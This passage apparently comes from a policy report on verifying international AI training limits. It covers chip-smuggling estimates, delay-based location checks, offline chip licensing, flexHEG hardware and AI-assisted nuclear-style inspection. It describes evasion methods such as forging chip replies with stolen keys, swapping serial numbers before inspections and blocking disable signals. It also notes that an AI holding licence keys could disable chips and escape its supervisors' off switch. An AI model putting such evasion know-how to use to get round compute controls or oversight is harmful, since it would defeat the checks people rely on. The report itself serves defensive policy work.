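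The gateway doesn't detect secret training. It also can't stop a technician from walking out with a disk or a hidden transmitter from sending data by radio, so someone has to guard the building as well. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. No government has paid for one, which is a little surprising given how much governments already spend on AI.

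### From eight chips to a hundred thousand

The experiments are tiny compared with the training runs they are meant to help detect. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and the two tests with probes used one chip each. Kimpson's test used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings total about 117 chip-hours, whereas a 90-day run on 325 chips takes 702,000.

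Training that uses several chips together may be easier to detect, because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, which the operator must also hide. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training of this kind, even when it had not seen the disguise before. But a large site also has far more innocent activity that could be mistaken for training. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor, and each monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour unless they found a good way to combine them.

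The opponents were also much weaker than a government would be. In every test, the researchers who built the detector chose the disguises themselves, on small budgets. A state could practise disguising its training runs for a year before it signed an agreement. Nobody has yet tested any of these methods at a frontier data centre against people with that much time and money.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for pilot programmes and *red teaming*, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company could lend part of a working data centre to two teams for a few months, with one hiding a training run and the other looking for it. The hiding team should get at least as much money as the searching team, because a government that cheated on a treaty would not try to save money on hiding its training runs.

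## The export-control record: smuggling and chip tracking

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have been trying to hide AI chips from the US government for years. Although the controls don't limit training and China never agreed to them, they are the nearest thing to a real test of policing compute, because officials have to trace small, valuable chips while people with a lot of money at stake mislead them.

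The US government has also repeatedly changed which chips it restricts. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it relented in July. That December it announced it would allow exports of the H200, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The amount of smuggling therefore depends partly on which exports were legal at the time.

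### How many chips got through

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate, given in an interview (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*), probably comes from Epoch AI, whose median is 466,000 chips. Many of these chips are newer than the H100, so together they equal about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be enough for 2,000 clusters, each large enough to break Scher and colleagues' ban in 90 days.

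Nobody has counted these chips directly, so Epoch AI blended two estimates made by different methods. The first starts with chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 of these, equal to 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then increased the total to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had detected about 25% of all smuggling (plausible range 10% to 80%). This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

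The second estimate starts with the people who sell smuggled chips in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and got a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

The two results are close, but this is only mildly reassuring because both methods are so uncertain. The detection rate is the weakest part, because Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. The second method also follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, so the similarity between the two organisations' figures is not independent confirmation. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved around 140,000 chips in 2024.

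Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in the known allegations. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over a scheme that allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centres accounted for only about 86,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the roughly 50,000 missing chips are in China.

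Other cases are much smaller. According to FDD (2026), prosecutors accused four people in November 2025 of using a Florida front company and $4 million from Chinese firms to buy chips. A month later they unsealed an indictment accusing another American operation of sending $160 million worth of chips to China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

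The controls have worked somewhat like a tax on buyers. Epoch AI estimates that chips sell on the black market for up to twice the manufacturer's price. At double the price, the 325 H100s needed to break the draft ban in 90 days would cost about $20 million instead of $10 million, which wouldn't deter a well-funded company, let alone a government.

### How the smuggling came to light

Journalists found much of the evidence by asking the smugglers. In mid-2024, reporters from The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million, according to congressional testimony by Allen. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising online, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. The sellers could operate openly because selling the chips isn't illegal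 in China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) drew on private messages.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, relies on more conventional sources: trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' disclosures of their own violations, and visits to foreign buyers. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts a Reuters report that US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. But the bureau's resources are extremely limited, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can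 divert it.

Announced inspections worked badly. Allen describes smugglers who had already sent their servers to China when they learned of an upcoming inspection. They copied the servers' serial numbers onto other machines and showed those to the inspectors. A treaty inspectorate that counts chips by serial number would need to guard against the same trick by making surprise visits or verifying each chip's identity electronically.

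In the two largest cases, the warning signs were in ordinary business records. Megaspeed's imports didn't match its inventory. According to the Super Micro indictment, the company that bought the servers had no room to store or use so many of them. An aligned AI given such records to compare should notice both problems, probably within days.

Earlier detection would have mattered. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of the Super Micro servers reached China in April and May 2025. If those servers contained the same mix of chips as the rest, they had the computing power of about 29,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days. The charges came nearly ten months later. The Commerce Department had held shipments to the buyer well before then, but that could not recover the chips already in China.

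Nvidia at first dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales", according to FDD. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### Asking a chip where it is

*Location verification* is a technical check of where a chip physically is. It would give officials a way to follow chips after export, which they currently lack. The most promising version measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

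1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in each chip and keeps a record of how to recognise that key's signature.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a *challenge*, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from something that holds the right key.
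5. The server uses the delay to calculate the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a message is sent to it, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is usually closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and both the network and the chip need time to process the message.

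A cheat can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so they can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method is therefore well suited to showing that a chip is *not* in China. For example, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be within 1,500 km of it, even if the cheat uses radio links, in which signals cover about 300 km per millisecond. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore.

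Chips near a border must reply much faster. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there could rule out a location across the border only if the chip replied within about 1.5 milliseconds. Using several servers can narrow down the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to find a particular building.

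Satellite navigation is more precise, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the delay-based method as harder to fake. IAPS also found that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap. Engineers have since demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

The check fails if someone steals the chip's key. If someone extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen and copies it to a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer can answer every challenge on time while the chip trains a model in China. The key therefore has to be stored in hardware that is very hard to open or read, and the software that handles it has to resist tampering.

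An owner can also disconnect the chip. If the verifier has a list of every chip sold, a missing response is suspicious, but the chip might be broken, in storage or at a site with a bad connection. If many chips from one order stop responding in the same week, somebody should visit the buyer.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show what a chip is doing or who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats verifying a chip's location, user and use as separate tasks. To enforce a training limit, location verification would have to be combined with detectors or inspections inside the data centre.

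### CSET's comparison

In autumn 2026 CSET published the most thorough comparison so far of ways to locate exported chips. It covered physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of hardware that owners mail in, inventory software, and several kinds of automatic geolocation. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the delay-based check, which CSET calls "ping-based location verification", met all four criteria; the other methods were not secure enough.

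The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. An inspector has to travel to every site, whereas a server can send another challenge for almost nothing. The result depends on the costs and cheating rates that the researchers included.

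CSET recommends relying mainly on the delay-based check and adding a small number of physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. The aim is modest, judging by Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers. The check would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading it. Feldgoise says no one can know how much smuggling this would deter, and that preventing all of it would be impossible. Some smuggling may be acceptable for export controls, since denying China most of the chips still slows its developers. Far less would be acceptable under a ban on dangerous training runs.

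### Using chips without moving them

A Chinese company that can rent chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. The estimates of smuggling leave out rented chips because the United States generally allowed such rentals, with some restrictions on users and uses.

It closed much of this gap in November 2026. A rule announced on 16 November, and effective three days later, requires an overseas data centre to have a US licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

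Under US chip rules, a chip's score is usually its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits used to store each number. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit of 12 million points equals about 760 H100s. A cluster just below that limit could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks. This makes the rule far too loose to enforce the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, but it would catch a customer that rented enough chips in one place to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

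This rule is closer to a training limit than ordinary export controls are, because it regulates how much compute a customer gets instead of where the chips are. But enforcing it requires knowing who the customer is. The front companies that buy chips for smugglers could also rent them, and a developer could spread its work over several providers. A location check would not reveal either arrangement.

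Nvidia now requires *neoclouds*, companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power, to hand over lists of their customers before it allocates any chips, Faisal writes, citing The Information. On 30 November it also said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must start using it.

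A chip supplier with this much market power can impose checks faster than most governments can. But it loses sales when it turns customers away, so a treaty inspectorate couldn't rely only on the supplier's own account of where the chips are.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has spent a year and a half on a bill that would require chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill required "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

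A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location checks, statements by companies and periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, compares the deadlines with those in the original:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
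|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Companies report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce Department finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce Department requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if it finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones not until the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could remove the evidence beforehand. The case of the copied serial numbers suggests this is a serious weakness.

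The chip industry has resisted tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says that in technical discussions the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

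Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence came less than three weeks after the report, and it's hard to argue that a check is infeasible while requiring customers to use something similar. The industry could still reasonably doubt that such tools would work against owners who tamper with them, and demonstrations with cooperative owners don't resolve that doubt.

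By July 2026, supporters were trying to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to include all three (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The Act is now likely to become law, but the final text of the defence bill had not appeared by the next day and the Act isn't law yet.

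According to Faisal, the bill would have the Commerce Department require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". CSET found that inventory software isn't secure enough, so if the department accepts inventory monitoring alone, exporters could comply with the law without giving inspectors any reliable evidence of where their chips are.

### What would change under a treaty

The United States imposed its export controls on a country that opposes them, so the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents do not show that compute is impossible to police. Chinese police have no reason to arrest people for selling chips that are legal to sell there, and Chinese customs officers have no reason to stop the chips at the border. If China wanted a training limit, its government could search warehouses and question importers, using legal powers that American investigators will never have in China.

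A treaty limiting training would also have a different aim from export controls, which fail whenever a restricted chip reaches China, even if a bank uses it to answer customers' questions. The treaty could tolerate that chip as long as its owner declares it and inspectors can check its use. The smugglers' customers have been hiding their chips from Washington, but many may have had little reason to hide them from Beijing.

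The American effort has been half-hearted as well. An understaffed bureau enforced the rules for four years without a reliable way to locate a chip after export. Meanwhile, the government approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies, according to documents described in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). Enforcers with more funding, location checks, and capable AI analysts should do better.

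On the other hand, the smugglers were businesspeople who had to advertise. A government that secretly broke a treaty could buy chips through its own agencies and order its customs officers to look away, leaving no sellers for journalists to interview. It might also have signed so that its rivals would stop, so its signature wouldn't prove that it wanted the limit. In that case, the enforcers would be in the Commerce Department's position again, but against an opponent richer and better organised than the smugglers.

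The record also suggests that small clusters would be hard to prevent. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. An ordinary black-market purchase was therefore roughly large enough to violate a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP within a few months. Even if a treaty cut smuggling by 99% from Epoch AI's median estimate, 6,600 H100-equivalents would still be smuggled over two years, enough for twenty such clusters.

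A threshold of 10²⁶ looks more enforceable, since both alleged diversions of tens of thousands of chips were discovered, though nobody knows how many others were not. Both were discovered after the chips had gone, which still allows prosecution but may be too late to stop a training run.

Any future treaty would have to deal with the chips that smugglers have already delivered. Their owners will be reluctant to register them if that means confessing to a crime under American law or losing the hardware. The United States could offer an amnesty for chips declared before a deadline. That would reward people who broke the export rules, but it would probably reveal more hidden chips than several more years of prosecutions.

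## Hardware designs: licensed chips and remote disablement

A smuggled chip would be worth much less if it stopped working after a few days. Engineers have proposed *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, which are functions built into or attached to a chip that report on, limit or disable its use. Some would let enforcers stop a forbidden training run without entering the building, or even knowing where it is. Most are still only proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use, and classes off switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

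### A chip that needs permission

With a simple remote off switch, an authority sends a signal and the chip shuts down. The owner can defeat this by unplugging the network cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore makes "off" the normal state, so that a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. This is *offline licensing*, and it works as follows:

1. When the owner switches the chip on, its allowance is zero and it can't do any useful work.
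2. The chip generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority over the internet or, from an isolated site, on a disk.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

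The authority disables a chip by not signing its next licence. Shielding the building doesn't prevent this, and the random number stops the owner from reusing a licence.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had already described a version that measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. The sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests counting operations or memory transfers instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "pause button" because governments could use it to halt large training runs on chips they had already let people buy.

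### How long a licence can last

Ten thousand H100s at 40% use perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Suppose an authority discovers that the owner of these chips plans to train a forbidden model, so it stops renewing their licences, which have 60 days left. The owner can still perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. To keep the owner below 10²⁴ FLOP, the licences have to expire within about three days.

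In general, the longest safe licence is the training limit divided by the combined speed of all the chips the owner could use together.

| H100s | Longest licence for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Longest licence for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 325 | 90 days | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

These figures assume that the run starts only when the authority stops renewing. If the owner of 10,000 chips had already done 90% of the work, they could finish it in another seven hours. While the renewals continue, a licensed chip can be used to train a forbidden model as easily as to answer customers' questions, so licensing doesn't replace detection.

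Short licences also leave sites less time to recover from an outage. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so a site that loses its connection has time to restore it, use a satellite link or send somebody with a disk. Licences of that length would be comfortably short enough for a 100,000-chip site under a limit of 10²⁶, but far too long under a limit of 10²⁴.

A gentler version would slow unlicensed chips instead of stopping them. Ansari describes a RAND scheme that cuts their performance to 1% of normal. But 100,000 H100s at that speed would still pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so to enforce the draft's limit, chips at large sites would have to stop completely.

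An owner could also save up licences in case the authority stops issuing them. Petrie's 2024 proposal deals with this by requiring proof that a chip has used its previous licence before it gets another.

### Chips that enforce an agreed rule

Offline licensing stops everything a chip does, including work for hospitals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective design, the *flexHEG*. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the *guarantee processor*. All data entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor. Several governments could jointly sign a set of rules and install them on every chip, and the guarantee processor would block any work that broke the rules.

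To enforce a training limit, each guarantee processor attaches a receipt to its chip's results, recording how much computation produced them. The next chip adds its own computation to the total. Because the receipts trace back to the model's random initial weights, the processors can block the operation that would take a run past 10²⁴ FLOP. They can do this without an inspector first noticing the run, and without affecting the data centre's other customers.

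The rules can also expire. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless its owner installs an update every three months, or more often in a crisis. They also describe how rival governments could start without a shared rule-making body. Each government could lock its own chips into a rule for a fixed period if the other did the same, and neither could undo the lock early. If both promised to renew well before the period ended, a missed renewal would give the other side early warning.

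FlexHEGs could also just report on a chip's work and leave enforcement to governments. States should find this version easier to accept because it would give none of them new power to switch off another's chips. However, it would bring back the delay between finding a violation and stopping it.

The selective design is harder to build. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say good physical security and reliable methods of checking could take several years to develop. Ansari says nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues also expect flexHEGs to govern only the most compute-intensive AI development, because determined people will always find some chips without them. The design is therefore poorly suited to enforcing a limit that a developer could exceed with 325 chips.

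### Breaking the lock

The most ambitious defence against physical tampering is Petrie's 2025 design, which spreads thousands of small *security blocks* across each chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing. If any block is still locked, the chip's calculations come out wrong, so an attacker has to defeat all of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. With that many, an attacker who succeeded with each block 99.9% of the time would unlock only about one chip in 22,000, if the attempts were independent.

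The blocks wouldn't be independent if they all had the same flaw. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. Someone could also sabotage the blocks during manufacture, and the proposed defence is to take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the design.

Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Resisting a government with its own chip engineers is a more ambitious goal. A threshold of 10,000 chips is also too high for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. A laboratory that unlocked one chip a day would have 325 within eleven months.

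Ansari argues that states should aim for chips that show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than chips that nobody can open. This is sensible for declared sites, where inspectors can examine the chips, but it doesn't help with chips at secret sites, where an off switch would be most useful.

Stealing a key could be easier than opening thousands of chips. In the security-block design, the chip stores only the public half of the key, which can check signatures but can't create them, so there is nothing worth extracting. But a flexHEG signs its reports with a secret key stored inside it, and a thief who copied that key could forge reports. The flexHEG's case is supposed to erase the key if someone breaks in, and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

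The authority's own key is a more valuable target, because anyone who steals it can license every chip that relies on it. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several independent parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. The authority would also need to back up its key in several places, since destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips.

### Chips without the lock

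Nobody can add security blocks to the millions of AI chips already in use, but it might be possible to add licensing through their *firmware*, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. According to Petrie's 2024 proposal, the H100 already appears to have the necessary features, such as checking that its firmware comes from Nvidia and preventing a return to older versions. Robust licensing firmware might take six months to write, and chips could be running it within a year.

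Petrie doesn't expect owners to install the firmware voluntarily, and suggests making it a legal requirement or a condition of the warranty and of future purchases. That should work on a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but not on a smuggler, who has no warranty and doesn't intend to deal with Nvidia directly. Under a treaty, inspectors could check the firmware when they register each chip, but again only at declared sites.

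*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is somewhat more optimistic about old hardware, and estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. New chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough are in use. A programme that started now would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

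By then the old chips might be a small share of the world's total, but whether they could be used to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP depends on how many there are. Even 1% of China's stock, as estimated by ChinaTalk, would be 28,000 H100-equivalents without a lock.

A country that makes its own chips can also leave out the licensing feature. Huawei's site at Horinger could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than nine hours, and US licensing would not affect it. Petrie and colleagues accept that any state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing ordinary ones. They reply that inspectors would watch the factories, and that a government might not gain enough from cheating to justify it.

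They support the second point with a simple model. In their example, a government that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race before others respond, uncontrolled development has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and victory is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. If losing is worth nothing, the expected value of cheating is at most about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.01, which is roughly equal to the value of 1 for keeping the agreement. At the same odds, a government that valued victory three times as highly as the existing balance of power would cheat, and flexHEGs can't change how much a government values victory.

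### The dispute over back doors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, about two weeks after the United States let sales of the chip resume. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' demands for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

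Nvidia then argued against off switches in general. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and notes that Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It compares an off switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

Its historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read messages encrypted with it. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, people lost confidence in it, and the government eventually abandoned the scheme.

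Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest here, and its strongest objections are to secret controls. A licensing system would be public, and Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG designs to be open to inspection by anyone. The licensing authority could also withhold a licence without remote access to the chip. But Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure applies to open designs too. If the authority were hacked or its computers failed for a week, chips with three-day licences would stop working worldwide, whatever they were being used for.

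China's reaction is also understandable, because no government would want its companies to depend on chips that a rival could disable by letting a license lapse. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes a cool reception in China for Nvidia's chips when sales resumed. An off switch that only the United States controlled would give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, which would soon reduce the number of chips the United States could disable.

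Nvidia has since moved towards monitoring chips, but not towards disabling them. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets data centres monitor their chips. Nvidia said the software could only read information and couldn't change how a chip worked, and repeated that its chips had no kill switches. Martin reports that Nvidia plans to make the software compulsory for neoclouds abroad, will keep checking in person that chips are where they should be, and is setting up a team to test the national security risks of its products. Nvidia still can't turn off a chip that goes missing, but it can refuse to sell the owner more chips. The Chip Security Act is also mainly about finding chips.

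### Earlier attempts to lock machines

In the best-known case of remote disablement, a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, locked John Deere farm machinery that Russian troops had stolen. CNN reported in 2022 that the troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of machines and sent some to Chechnya, but the machines wouldn't start. The thieves were reportedly looking for someone to bypass the lock, and they could still sell the parts. The lock made the theft much less profitable, but it relied on a signal reaching the machines, and a careful owner of AI chips would block such a signal.

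Chipmaking equipment is a closer parallel. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. This capability has not been tested in a real emergency.

Nvidia's own experience is less encouraging. In 2021 it deliberately slowed cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards to keep them available for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by the next year miners had a way around it on the others. Petrie argues that licensing would be simpler than such a limit because the chip doesn't have to recognise any particular kind of work. By the same reasoning, flexHEGs would be harder than licensing because they have to recognise particular kinds of work.

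Customers will accept some hardware locks if the terms are clear. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra processor features for a fee. But Intel's customers chose that arrangement and had little reason to spend a billion dollars breaking it.

### What an aligned AI could do, and who should hold the keys

An aligned AI would be most useful before anyone manufactured the chips. A flaw in a security block is permanent, and if Nvidia signed a faulty version of the firmware, an owner who avoided later updates could exploit the fault indefinitely. An AI could test every design and firmware release by attacking it before the authority approved it, and could compare images of dismantled chips with the plans. Petrie and colleagues propose using AI to write the software that checks what chips do, and devoting at least as much computing power to other AIs that look for mistakes in it.

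Attackers will have AI too, and theirs will keep improving after the chip is finished. A lock designed with the best AI of 2028 may have to withstand attacks that use the best AI of 2034. This is a good reason to replace chips regularly and to keep as much of the system as possible in updatable software. Open designs would also let China search for flaws with its own AI, so it wouldn't have to rely on an American AI's finding that there are none.

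Deciding who holds the signing keys is a harder problem. If the United States and China hold one each and a licence needs only one signature, either government can license its own secret project. Requiring both signatures would let either government shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Adding more countries makes both kinds of abuse harder. With nine key holders and five signatures needed, a government would need four partners either to license a forbidden run or to shut down a rival's data centres. Ansari rates shared control as speculative, partly because nobody has settled what happens when a key holder fails to respond.

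Petrie and colleagues would soften the consequences with a "bill of rights" that lets an unlicensed chip keep doing small or clearly safe jobs. Hospitals, for example, could keep running an approved model during a dispute. But owners can't easily be forced to update these rights, so any loophole might last as long as the chip.

Petrie would not let chip companies decide who gets a licence, because refusing customers is bad for their business. People also could not sign each licence by hand, because a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion licences a day. Software would have to renew the licences automatically, and people would only decide when to stop renewing them.

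An aligned AI could recommend refusing a license, but it shouldn't hold the keys used to issue them. If it did, it could disable every licensed chip in the world by letting the licenses expire, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by "burn all GPUs". It would probably also be running on licensed chips itself, so its supervisors would lose one way to switch it off.

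## Tests of AI systems as analysts and inspectors

The jobs proposed for an aligned AI, from comparing trade records to reading training code, are worth giving to it only if it does them well and both sides can rely on the results. Researchers can test current models on both points. The few published tests of AI doing inspection work are encouraging, but the 2026 findings on reliability are mostly bad.

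### AI in nuclear inspections

The closest existing work is nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That year it also checked over 24,000 seals, operated almost 1,400 cameras and bought about 2,800 commercial satellite images.

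Inspectors have to review footage from nuclear safeguards cameras, and nearly all of it is routine. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that marks the periods in which something relevant may have happened. The centre, part of the European Commission, built it with inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear safeguards authority. In one six-month period, the tool cut the number of events that inspectors had to review closely from 700 to 11.

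The centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but it gives no miss rate. Even if inspectors checked all 689 discarded events and found that none mattered, the true miss rate could still, at 95% confidence, be about 0.4% of discarded events, or three in the next six months. Ordinary footage is also a poor test of how the tool would handle a real theft, because thefts are so rare and a competent thief would try to make one look like routine maintenance. Inspectors would have to stage thefts to measure how well the tool detects them.

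In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) describe more flexible tools that let an inspector type a description of what to look for, using models that handle both images and text. They tried some of these tools in a training exercise, processing the images overnight and presenting the results on the last day. The participants liked typing their questions, which is a good sign for adoption but doesn't show how often the tools would miss something.

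The IAEA also uses AI to sort public information, such as scientific papers, but people draw the conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the IAEA's report on a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, states that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend findings about a state. NEI Magazine quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right".

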